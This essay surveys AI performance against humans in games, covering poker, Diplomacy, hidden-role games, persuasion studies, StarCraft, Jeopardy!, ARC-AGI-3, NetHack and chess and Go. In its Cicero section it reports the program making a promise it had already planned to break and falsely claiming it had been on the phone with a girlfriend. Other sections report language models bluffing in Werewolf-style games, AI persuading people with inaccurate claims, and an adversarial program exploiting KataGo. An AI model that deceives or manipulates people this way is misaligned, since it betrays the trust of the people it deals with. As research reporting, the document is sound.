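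It also avoided revealing its cards. Before acting, it worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, balanced its bets across all of them, and then played the hand it had.

Thirteen professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker, played against Pluribus five at a time. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days and split $50,000 according to their results. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could study one another's habits and the program's. Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, which Facebook, Brown's employer, put at about $1,000 an hour if each chip were worth a dollar. In a second test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program and lost an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands. Elias held the record for World Poker Tour titles and Ferguson had won six World Series of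 Poker events, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

Luck can seriously affect the results even over 10,000 hands. The first result was a little under two standard errors above zero and the second a little over two. Together they are fairly convincing, since a program that broke even on average would do this well about once in 500 tries. The program's winnings were also fairly steady over the 12 days, which suggests that the professionals did not find a weakness they could exploit.

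Pluribus's play matched professional opinion in some ways but not others. Early in training, it sometimes entered a hand by merely matching the big blind, which most players consider weak, but it gradually stopped doing so. However, it often opened the betting in a round after only calling in the previous one, a play known as a "donk bet" that poker players usually regard as a mistake.

Discover, Engelking's magazine, reported the result in July 2019 in *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em*, three and a half years after his article. The test used six players, not ten, but six are enough to raise the theoretical problems of a game with many opponents.

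### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

Poker players have little reason to cooperate, but players of the board game Diplomacy need allies to get far. Seven players control the European powers before the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then everyone reveals their moves at the same time. Promises are not binding, so players have to win the trust of people who have good reason to distrust them.

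Self-play alone does not work well here, for the same reason it causes trouble in bridge bidding. Researchers at Meta had used self-play to build a program that was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy without messages, but a similar program did badly in games with several humans.

Their next program, Cicero, joined a language model to a planner. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how it conducted a negotiation:

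1. From the board and the messages so far, Cicero predicts what each player will do.
2. It chooses the moves for itself that do best against those predictions, while staying reasonably consistent with what it has said.
3. For each player it writes to, it combines its own planned moves with moves it would like that player to make, chosen from those the player might plausibly accept. The researchers call this combination an *intent*.
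4. The language model writes a message that fits the intent.
5. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the intent or would damage Cicero's position, for example by revealing an attack.

Cicero repeated the planning whenever it sent or received a message. The team trained the language model on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 games that people had played online. A second model labelled each message with the moves it implied, so that the language model learned which words go with which plans.

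The predictions in the first step take the place of a player's insight into other people. For each player, Cicero looks for the strategy with the highest value of

expected result − λ × distance from typical human play.

When the number λ is large, the formula predicts that a player will do what people usually do after such a conversation, and when λ is small, that the player will do whatever serves them best. Cicero in effect takes into account whether the sender of a message would gain by breaking a promise and how often people break such promises, without trying to judge whether the message is a lie.

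In one example, Cicero is playing France and offers England peace. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85 per cent chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and pulls back its own. If England replies angrily, Cicero predicts an attack and strikes first. If England agrees on condition that France also moves two armies away from the coast, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because moving them would leave it exposed.

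In 2022 Cicero played 40 games in an online league, with each negotiation limited to five minutes. Its opponents did not know that they were playing a program. No player said during a game that they suspected Cicero was a machine, although one did in a chat afterwards. Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent of the available score, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents, and finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

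### Did Cicero win by talking?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much of Cicero's success came from negotiation. They had copies of Cicero, some able to send messages and some not, play one another in 180 games. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, a gain too small to distinguish from zero, while starting as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

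In 24 later games, two to four people played against copies of Cicero, and a copy won 20 of them. Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally good. It also did better than people who played the same country. As Austria it finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres against 1.0 for the humans, but its lead was small as Italy, which has to coordinate armies and fleets carefully, at 4.1 against 3.9.

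People were better than Cicero at persuasion. Before each negotiation, the players recorded the moves they intended to make. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a player as persuaded if he then made an unplanned move that another player had suggested. People's suggestions to other people succeeded 21.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10.9 per cent for Cicero's. The players in this study knew that some opponents were programs, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which.

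Diplomacy therefore supports part of the sceptics' case, because persuasion required something that people had and Cicero lacked. But the sceptics also assumed that a player could not win without it, and Cicero's tactics were good enough to compensate.

### Did Cicero lie?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the developers, went further and said that it would never intentionally backstab. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the records of its games and disagreed. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero had planned the invasion before making the promise, so the betrayal was not a later change of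 plan.

On another occasion, technical trouble took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero's design explains some of this behaviour. Its messages reflected its plan at the time of writing, but it could change that plan later, and the filters removed messages that would have warned a victim. The claim about a girlfriend probably came from the language model's imitation of human players, since an intent covered only moves on the board. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) attributes the deception to the game, which penalises players for disclosing hostile plans, since the developers had tried to exclude deceptive messages from the training data.

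Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to detect broken commitments, and it flagged 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to humans and 1.5 per cent of humans' messages to one another. These rates are rough, because only about half the flagged cases were real. Even so, Cicero seems to have been more honest than the people it played against. They still suspected it more, marking 14.4 per cent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of the messages from other humans.

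The players were also poor at spotting real lies. They admitted to 45 lies in messages to other humans, and the recipients caught five of them. People may read each other better across a table than in text, but this ability, which was supposed to decide such games, was weak here.

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested several of them as France against six copies of a small model, and the larger ones did better. OpenAI's o3 built a large army while staying on good terms with the other players. The small model was a weak opponent, so the scores do not show how the tested models would do against people.

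### Games of hidden roles

In Mafia, also called Werewolf, a few players secretly form a team and know one another. They eliminate one of the other players each night, and each day everyone discusses who the culprits might be and votes somebody out. The game consists almost entirely of conversation, so it tests the argument from psychology more directly than poker does.

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared 35 games of Mafia between copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o with 28 between people. They gave the transcripts to another language model and asked it to name the two mafia players. It identified at least one in 52 per cent of attempts on the machine games and 59 per cent on the human ones, compared with about 40 per cent expected from guessing. Kao and colleagues concluded that the machines deceived better than people. The evidence is thin, because a gap of that size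 could easily arise by chance with so few games. The transcripts also differed greatly, as messages averaged 110 words in the machine games and six in the human ones.

Games between people and machines have had the opposite result. In *CaM-Wolf* (2026), people won 45.2 per cent of their games of Werewolf and a simple language-model agent won 20.0 per cent. The other players voted against the agent far more often than against the human. The agent was only a baseline for comparison with the researchers' own trained system, and it used a model from 2024.

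Players can sometimes win these games without much insight into other people. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on them whose villagers learned to copy their Seer, the one villager who can check another player's role each night. In one game the other three villagers repeated most of the Seer's speech word for word, and all four voted out a werewolf. The model also copied in Chameleon, a game it had not trained on, in which one player has to hide that he does not know the secret word. It repeated another player's clue and accusation, and the group voted out an innocent person.

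Stronger models do more than copy. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) pitted current models against one another in Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf. Patel saw the evil team improvise bluffs to carry out secret schemes and the good team reason together to expose them, though he also saw limits in the models' long-term strategy. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had added Werewolf and poker to its public benchmark in February 2026. Both tests compare models with other models rather than with leading human players, so neither provides a milestone.

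### Persuading people

The best comparison with human experts comes from outside games. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI model or a person. The human persuaders included 87 winners of an online persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

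Compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and the models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

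The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could provide. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

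Most human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts, but their conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. As in Deep Blue's chess victory, the machine outdid people through volume, without surpassing them in the skill they thought mattered. Still, the AI tied with expert debaters at equal speed, so it had reached their level, at least in writing.

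The AI was also better at raising money. After a conversation with the AI or a professional fundraiser, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The study covered only text conversations between strangers, so experienced negotiators or people talking face to face might do better.

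### Kasparov in 1997

Champions also use psychology to put opponents under pressure. In *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, Garry Kasparov described chess to Doggers as a brutal game of "psychological domination". A computer does not feel dominated, so only Kasparov was under that kind of pressure in the 1997 match.

Deep Blue unsettled Kasparov in the second game. Chess programs usually captured undefended pieces at once, so Kasparov offered a pawn, expecting Deep Blue to take it. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) recounts that it declined the pawn and kept up its attack. To Kasparov and many spectators, this looked like human planning. He began to suspect that a person had intervened, though there was no real evidence, and asked for records of the computer's calculations. IBM did not hand them over until after the match.

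He also overestimated what the machine could calculate. Near the end of the second game, he could have forced a draw by checking the king repeatedly. He told Doggers that he would have tried this against a human, but he assumed that the computer could not have missed it, and resigned. The next day he learned from people who had followed the game on the internet that the computer had missed it.

Kasparov said that the second game haunted him for the rest of the match. He drew the next three, then played the sixth without a rest day beforehand. He chose an opening he rarely used, made a mistake on the seventh move and resigned after the nineteenth. "I think psychologically I was already crushed," he said. He is explaining his own defeat, and he takes part of the blame for the schedule because he had agreed to it. But the score supports his view that the second game was important. If he had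 played on and drawn it, and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

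## Games that need speed, physical skill or general knowledge

When Deep Blue played Kasparov, an IBM engineer read its moves from a screen and made them on the board. In chess, Go and poker, players take turns and know the rules, and a program can receive everything it needs as a short list of symbols. After machines had won at these games, a sceptic could still argue that the games left out what was hard for machines, such as acting without a pause, controlling a body, knowing about the world, or working out a game that nobody has explained. These claims held up much longer than the ones about chess.

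### Playing without turns

In StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game, two players gather resources, build armies and fight without taking turns, so anyone who stops to think falls behind. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units. In autumn 2016 Shane Riczu wrote in a University of Alberta magazine that top human players had so far "steamrolled" AI at StarCraft. A year later the Korean professional Song Byung-gu beat four programs at the original StarCraft in under half an hour.

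In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 at StarCraft II against Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who was not playing his usual army, and then 5–0 against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. The number of options had looked like a serious obstacle. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, DeepMind's paper on a later version, counts about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, compared with about 200 in Go. AlphaStar's network avoids comparing them all by building each action in stages, choosing a type of action, the units to carry it out, a target, and how long to wait before looking again. It first learned to imitate human games and then trained by self-play in a league, where some copies trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

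AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute to MaNa's 390, although many viewers thought it had clicked faster than its opponents. But in battles it had bursts of more than 1,000 a minute, and its clicks landed exactly where it aimed them. It also saw every visible part of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera around. In January 2019 MaNa won a live game against a version that had to use the camera, though that version had trained for only a week.

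AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* concludes that superior speed and accuracy were probably the main reason for AlphaStar's wins, but warns that counting actions per minute is a poor way to show it, because humans make many clicks that do nothing and a click in battle is worth more than one at the player's base. A former semi-professional player, replying on the forum LessWrong, thought the whole argument misguided. In his view, skill at StarCraft is the ability to work out the right actions very quickly, so a machine that does this faster is better at the game.

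He has a point about decisions, but not about physical speed. A professional may know what to do with twenty units and be physically unable to do it in time. A machine that beats the professional that way wins partly because it can act faster, not because it makes better decisions.

DeepMind tested this by removing most of the advantage. DeepMind (2019) announced a version that used a camera, played all three of the game's armies, and followed speed limits agreed with Wünsch. It could make no more than 22 different actions in five seconds, or 264 a minute, whereas professionals make more than 300, according to Scientific American. Its peak rates were also well below theirs. Playing anonymously online, it reached Grandmaster, the top league. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* put it in the top 0.15 per cent of the European region's 90,000 players, or about the top 135,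 but noted that it could not beat the very best.

The AI researcher Jon Dodge told Scientific American that he had not expected AI to be "essentially" superhuman at StarCraft for another couple of years. Once AlphaStar played at roughly human speed, it was not reliably stronger than the best players, so it was not superhuman in the strict sense. Speed therefore explains part of the 5–0 scores, but AlphaStar also made good decisions, since it still outplayed almost everyone at that speed.

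OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base. It lost two exhibition games to professional teams in August 2018 and beat the world champions OG 2–0 the following April. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) also describes a four-day public trial in which the system won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. OpenAI gave it a reaction delay averaging 217 milliseconds, close to a person's. However, it received the state of the game as data instead of reading it from a screen, and handwritten rules chose which items its characters bought. The biggest restriction was that both teams had to choose from 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. The results show that machines could coordinate a team in real time, but OpenAI ended the project without attempting the full game, so it is unknown how well they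 would have done with every character.

### Cars, drones and table tennis

Sony's Gran Turismo Sophy drove simulated cars in the racing game *Gran Turismo Sport*. In July 2021 it set faster laps than some of the best human drivers when each drove alone, but four Sophy cars lost a team contest to four humans by 86 points to 70. Racing in traffic also requires overtaking, defending and avoiding penalties for collisions. Sony's team changed the training, and Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 points to 52. Its speed did not depend only on fast reactions, since it still drove a faster lap than any human when the researchers delayed its information by 200 milliseconds.

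Sophy trained and raced in the same simulation, but a real machine has to deal with motors, air and cameras that never behave exactly as a simulation predicts. Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, flew through seven gates using only an onboard camera, motion sensor and computer. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues, who described it in *Nature* in 2023, trained it in simulation and then measured how real flights differed. They added those differences to the simulation and continued training Swift in it.

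Swift raced three champion pilots and won 15 of 25 races. An evenly matched opponent would do at least that well about one time in five, so the races alone do not prove that Swift was better. Its fastest time was half a second ahead of the best human's, which is stronger evidence. Swift also reacted in about 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots needed about 220. But its designers had prepared it for one track in one hall, while the pilots could have flown on a different course or in different light.

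In April 2025 an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology, using a single camera, won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi that included three former champions of the Drone Racing League. The course was long, and the Delft team had not designed it.

Table tennis is harder, because the ball spins and the opponent tries to make each return difficult. The table below gives the main results.

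| Year | Robot | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind | Beginners | Won every match |
| 2024 | Google DeepMind | Intermediate players | Won 55 per cent |
| 2024 | Google DeepMind | Advanced players | Lost every match |
| 2026 | Sony's Ace | Five elite players | Won 3 matches, lost 2 |
| 2026 | Sony's Ace | Two professionals | Lost both matches |

The DeepMind robot could not serve, so its matches used altered rules. Ace played by the normal rules, but it tracked the ball with a ring of cameras around the court, which no human player has. Sony has since reported wins over professionals with improved versions. In two years robots went from losing every match against advanced amateurs to competing with professionals, but the best players in the world are still ahead of anything Ace has shown in a long public series.

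### Watson and the buzzer

The quiz show *Jeopardy!* covers every subject, and its clues are full of puns and indirect hints. Contestants who answer wrongly lose money. The claim that machines lacked general knowledge seemed safe there, because nobody could write down everything that a contestant might need. IBM's team, led by David Ferrucci, did not try to. They gave Watson about 200 million pages of text and no internet connection, and it handled each clue as follows:

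1. It analysed the grammar to find what kind of thing the clue asked for, such as a city or an author.
2. It ran many different searches and collected a hundred or more possible answers.
3. It looked for evidence for each candidate. More than a hundred scoring programs checked, for example, whether the dates fitted or whether a passage mentioned the candidate in similar words.
4. A formula that had learned from old *Jeopardy!* clues combined the scores into a probability that each candidate was right.
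5. If the best probability was high enough, given the state of the game, Watson pressed the buzzer.

In February 2011 Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the most successful players on Jeopardy!, and won more than three times as much money as either of them. Both complained mildly about the buzzer. Contestants may not press it until the host finishes reading and a light comes on, and anyone who presses early is locked out for a quarter of a second. Watson received an electronic signal when the light came on and could press within about a hundredth of a second. People need about a fifth of a second to react to a light, so Jennings and Rutter could press before Watson only by guessing when the host would finish.

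Buzzer speed alone could give a player a large lead. Suppose three contestants each know the answer to 80 per cent of the clues. If they are equally fast, each answers about a third of the clues. If one is always fastest to the buzzer, that player answers 80 per cent and the others less than 10 per cent each, a lead of more than eight to one despite equal knowledge.

But a contestant who always buzzed first and was right only half the time would lose as much money as he won. Watson therefore had to be right on most of the clues it chose to answer before its speed could help, and no earlier program had come close to that. Jennings had also dominated his opponents by buzzing first. During his 74-game winning streak in 2004, he answered first on 62 per cent of the clues and got 92 per cent of those right.

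Contestants don't use the buzzer on the last clue of a game, because they all write down an answer. The match had two such clues, and Jennings and Rutter got both right. Watson got one right and answered "Toronto" to the other, which was in the category "U.S. Cities". Two clues are too few to show who knew more, but they don't suggest that Watson did. Watson's knowledge was good enough to compete, but its speed on the buzzer probably explains most of its winning margin.

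### Learning a game nobody has explained

By 2019 the best-supported objection was that machines needed far more practice than people. They won after practicing a single game for longer than any human could live, while a person can pick up a new game in minutes.

| Game | Machine's practice | Human practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 Atari games, 2015 | About 38 days per game | About 2 hours per game | Machine reached at least 75 per cent of the human score on 29 |
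| Dota 2, 2019 | About 45,000 years | A professional career | Machine won 2–0 |
| 26 Atari games, 2021 | 2 hours per game | About 2 hours per game | Machine scored 109 per cent of the human score on the median game |
| Gran Turismo, 2021 | More than 45,000 hours | A competitive career | Machine won the rematch |
| Drone racing, 2023 | 23 simulated days | Years of flying, then a week on the track | Machine won 15 of 25 races |

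A professional who played Dota 2 for ten hours a day over ten years would accumulate a little over four years of play, about one ten-thousandth of OpenAI Five's total. OpenAI Five therefore needed far more practice than a person does. This was less of a handicap than it looks, because simulated practice is quick and inexpensive (Swift's 23 days of it took 50 minutes on a desktop computer), but it matters wherever practice is slow or expensive. The second Atari result, from a program called EfficientZero, suggests that so much practice was needed because of the methods of the time.

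ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests the objection with 135 small puzzle games. Players see a grid and a list of available actions, but are not told the rules or the goal. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public played the games in San Francisco, with one attempt at each game and the same information as the AI models.

The foundation reports the human result as 100 per cent, meaning that at least two people beat each game. But in the 25 public games, people finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent, in sessions that allowed about ten minutes a game. Models are scored on how many actions they need on each level, compared with the median for people who completed it. That median excludes people who gave up or got stuck, so a typical participant would score well below 100 per cent.

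In July 2026 people still seemed far ahead of AI models at the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced part of the gap between people and models to the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move and kept only the notes it wrote. Eight of eleven human testers had finished one of the games, but no leading model got past its first level under the official harness. GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of that game when its reasoning was preserved.

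On 2 September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.95 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. Astra wrote itself notes in its own compact notation, recording where objects were and which moves would change them.

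The harness still makes a large difference. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores that the foundation published in December for the standard harness:

| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The foundation prefers the standard harness for comparing models because it treats them all alike. For comparing models with people, the harness that preserves reasoning seems fairer, because people remember their thoughts from one move to the next. Human players cost far less, at about $13 per game attempted, while Astra's best run through the test set cost nearly $19,000. The games are also short, turn-based and fully predictable, so success at them is weak evidence of success at longer and messier games.

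### NetHack and Pokémon

NetHack is longer and messier. The player explores a randomly generated dungeon of about fifty levels, and death ends the game for good. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) measured how far models got towards winning. GPT-5 scored 1.78 per cent when it chose every keystroke. When it could use ready-made skills, it scored 4.64 per cent and cost about an eighth as much to run.

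On 21 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on its third attempt, in 37,140 turns on a public server where people also play. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes the win, which Kenny believes is the first recorded by a language model. Astra wrote its own harness, with helper programs for the tedious parts and files for memory. It could look things up, including in the game's source code, but human players can too. Most people who play NetHack never win, and Kenny has been trying for years without success. Experts win many games in a row, so one win in three attempts places Astra well above ordinary players and below the best. Winning does not require general intelligence, since a handwritten program had won as early as 2015, and in November Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) described a win by their company's software in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*.

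Children usually finish a Pokémon game in about 30 hours. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 406 hours to finish *Pokémon Blue* in 2025. GPT-5 then completed *Pokémon Red* in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for OpenAI's earlier o3. TweakTown estimates that a human speedrunner needs roughly 2,000. Claude models took more than a year to finish, and *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* cautions that the harness changed often, so it is hard to know how much of the progress came from the model. Anthropic later announced that Claude Fable 5 had completed the game from screenshots alone, without maps or other aids. *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* points out that the company did not say how many steps or attempts this took.

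Pokémon is also familiar to a model trained on text from the internet. *The Brave Wanderer* reports that Fable 5 wrote down the name of an item 141 turns before the game first showed it. A person with a guidebook has the same advantage, so the achievement is still real, but this prior knowledge makes Pokémon a weaker test of learning than ARC-AGI-3.

AI performance in long games remains uneven. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) found that leading models win more than 90 per cent of games of *Slay the Spire*, a card game against the computer, at the easiest setting and at most 20 per cent at the hardest. The best human players of the original game win most of their games at its highest difficulty. In a 141-hour run of Minecraft, an open-ended building and survival game, GPT-6 Astra got further than any earlier AI. But after an exploding monster killed its character, the model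 spent several hours growing potatoes, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*.

### Moravec's observation

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or do intelligence tests like an adult, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He argued that natural selection has made animals extremely good at seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people are not very good at it and find it hard. A task that feels effortless to a person may therefore involve an enormous amount of computation that the person never notices.

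This rule predicted the order of machines' successes well. Machines beat champions at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, drones began beating champions around 2023, and table-tennis robots are only now starting to challenge professionals. Experts who forecast an early win at Angry Birds, a phone game about knocking down towers, were too optimistic. According to OpenAI's account of July 2026, GPT-5.6 had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, while it was still failing at puzzles that members of the public solve in ten minutes. The rule has exceptions. Bridge is a game for thoughtful adults, but no bridge program has reached a comparable milestone, and programs could match faces in photographs as well as people could before they beat Lee Sedol at Go.

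The same explanation is a reason to expect delay, but not to expect that a skill will stay out of reach. If perception is hard because it takes a lot of computation and because nobody can write down how they do it, then faster computers and programs that learn from examples should both help, and they did. Moravec drew this conclusion himself, and predicted in the same book that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. The length of the delay has varied widely. In StarCraft, machines went from losing badly to beating professionals in little more than a year. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's models went from 7.78 per cent to 99.95 per cent in eight weeks. People have been building table tennis robots since the 1980s.

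Kasparov repeated the observation in an August 2026 interview excerpted in Friedel's *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (2026). He gave walking, recognising a face and picking up an object as examples of things that toddlers do without effort but that are extraordinarily difficult for machines. Computers have recognised faces well for a decade. One of Friedel's readers commented that a robot in China had run 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, though running on a straight track is easier than crossing a cluttered room. Picking up whatever is lying around is the best of the three examples. Sony's Ace can return a spinning ball at professional speed, but it plays at one table with the bat already in its grip.

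## Finding the machine's weakness, or working with it

Programs became better than any human at chess by about 2006, and at Go about a decade later. People who accepted this could still argue that a clever opponent will always find a flaw in a program, or that a person working with a program will always beat the program alone. For some years, results in chess supported both claims. Both eventually failed in chess, but the claim about flaws has held up much better in Go.

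### Levy's quiet chess

At a party in Edinburgh in 1968, David Levy won a chess game against John McCarthy, a founder of AI research. Levy then bet him that no program would beat Levy at chess within ten years. Other researchers joined McCarthy's side. Seymour Papert, who had recently mocked Hubert Dreyfus for doubting chess programs, offered to bet that a program would beat Levy within five years, as Levy recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006).

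Levy defended the bet in Toronto in 1978 against CHESS 4.7, which ran on a mainframe in Minneapolis. He knew that it searched only a few moves ahead. Before each move, he checked that the program had no sequence of three, five or seven moves that would win a piece. Then he made quiet moves whose purpose lay far beyond its search. The program could not detect the danger, so it played aimlessly and sometimes weakened its own position.

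He overdid this in the first game and was lucky to draw it. He won the next two, then tried a sharp, unsound opening in the fourth and lost. In the fifth he went back to quiet play and won, taking the match 3.5–1.5.

The fourth game suggests that the style mattered, but the overall score does not. Levy thought he was at least 200 rating points stronger than the program. Under the standard rating formula, a player with a 200-point advantage scores 76 per cent on average. Levy scored 70 per cent, so he might also have won by playing normal chess.

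Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher who had lost £500 on the bet, later made a general case for Levy's method, quoted in Raymond Keene's *Computer slayer* (March 1989). Michie accepted that the best machines examined over 700,000 positions a second, but argued that they were vulnerable to "computer-hostile modes of play". Levy's motto was "do nothing — but do it very well". He kept the position blocked, so that there was little to calculate, until the program drifted into a position lost for long-term reasons its search could not detect. Michie added that stronger players often lost to programs because they gave in to the temptation to try tactics first.

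His evidence included a game by the journalist Dominic Lawson, a former county player. After about an hour's coaching from Levy, Lawson played Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue that had recently beaten the grandmaster Bent Larsen. In Standpoint's *Deep Thought Over Computers*, Lawson recalls that he had the advantage by about move 30. But a player usually needs tactics to turn that kind of advantage into a win, and when he tried some, he miscalculated and lost. He still came away believing that no computer would ever be stronger than the best humans, though he had found a weakness in only one program of the late 1980s.

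Levy tested the method himself at the end of 1989, when he played Deep Thought in London. He had prepared with Danny Kopec, the master who had helped him refine the do-nothing style for an easy win over the program Cray Blitz in 1984. He got a very good position in the first game, but quiet play could not make up for the difference in strength, and he lost all four games. He had predicted the 4–0 score because he knew the program was by then stronger than he had ever been.

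### When it stopped working in chess

Stronger players than Levy could still succeed with the style for more than a decade. Harding (2003), in *How Much Longer Can Man Match the Computer?*, describes Loek van Wely's win over the program Fritz at the Dutch championship in 2000. Van Wely advanced a wall of pawns, left Fritz no active moves, and had an unstoppable attack by move 25. Later that year, he drew two rapid games against Fritz and lost two. The time limit mattered a great deal, because players short of time make small tactical errors that programs exploit.

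Kasparov's attempt at anti-computer chess in 1997 went badly. Frederic Friedel of the software company ChessBase had told IBM's staff that Kasparov would win easily if he played that way, but that he never would. Kasparov did, giving up his usual openings, and won the first game. He lost the second after going back to a main-line opening, and he could not win promising positions in the next three.

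Vladimir Kramnik did better against Deep Fritz in 2002. He exchanged queens before move 10 in each of the first three games, which left little to calculate, and won two of them. In a later game the position was open with the queens still on, and Kramnik blundered a piece. In the next game he launched an attack, miscalculated and resigned, and the match as a whole ended in a draw.

Kasparov also won a strategic game against a version of Fritz in November 2003. But Michael Adams lost heavily to Hydra in 2005, and Kramnik did not win a game in his rematch with Deep Fritz in 2006. Until about 2003, the best humans could beat the best programs at normal speed with quiet play, but by 2006 this no longer worked.

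Playing to a program's weaknesses still produced an occasional odd win. In 2008 Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the strongest chess program, in an online game with three minutes a side. He locked the pawns and let Rybka win material. Rybka's evaluation function counted the extra material as a large advantage, so the program opened its own position to avoid a draw and lost after 271 moves.

### A ring of stones

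In Go, a group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, and the opponent captures it by filling the last such point. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a way of winning that strong programs fail to detect (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

They attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a second program, the attacker, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. The training took about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's had. An earlier attacker had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which a simple extra rule prevented. With that rule in place, training produced a different trick. In one game that the researchers analysed, it went as follows:

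1. At move 20, the attacker started a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group was doomed.
2. KataGo surrounded it, and the surrounding stones joined up into a closed ring.
3. From move 74 the attacker gradually surrounded the ring from outside, which took more than a hundred moves.
4. At move 189 it closed the last way out, and the ring could no longer escape capture.

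Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that someone with a few months' experience might find. In such games, its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until very late, often one move before the capture.

The attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the attacker won 97 per cent of its games. Even at ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home equipment, the attacker won 36 games out of 50.

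People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the top-ranked bot on the Go server KGS. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start. With that advantage, a professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs the same way.

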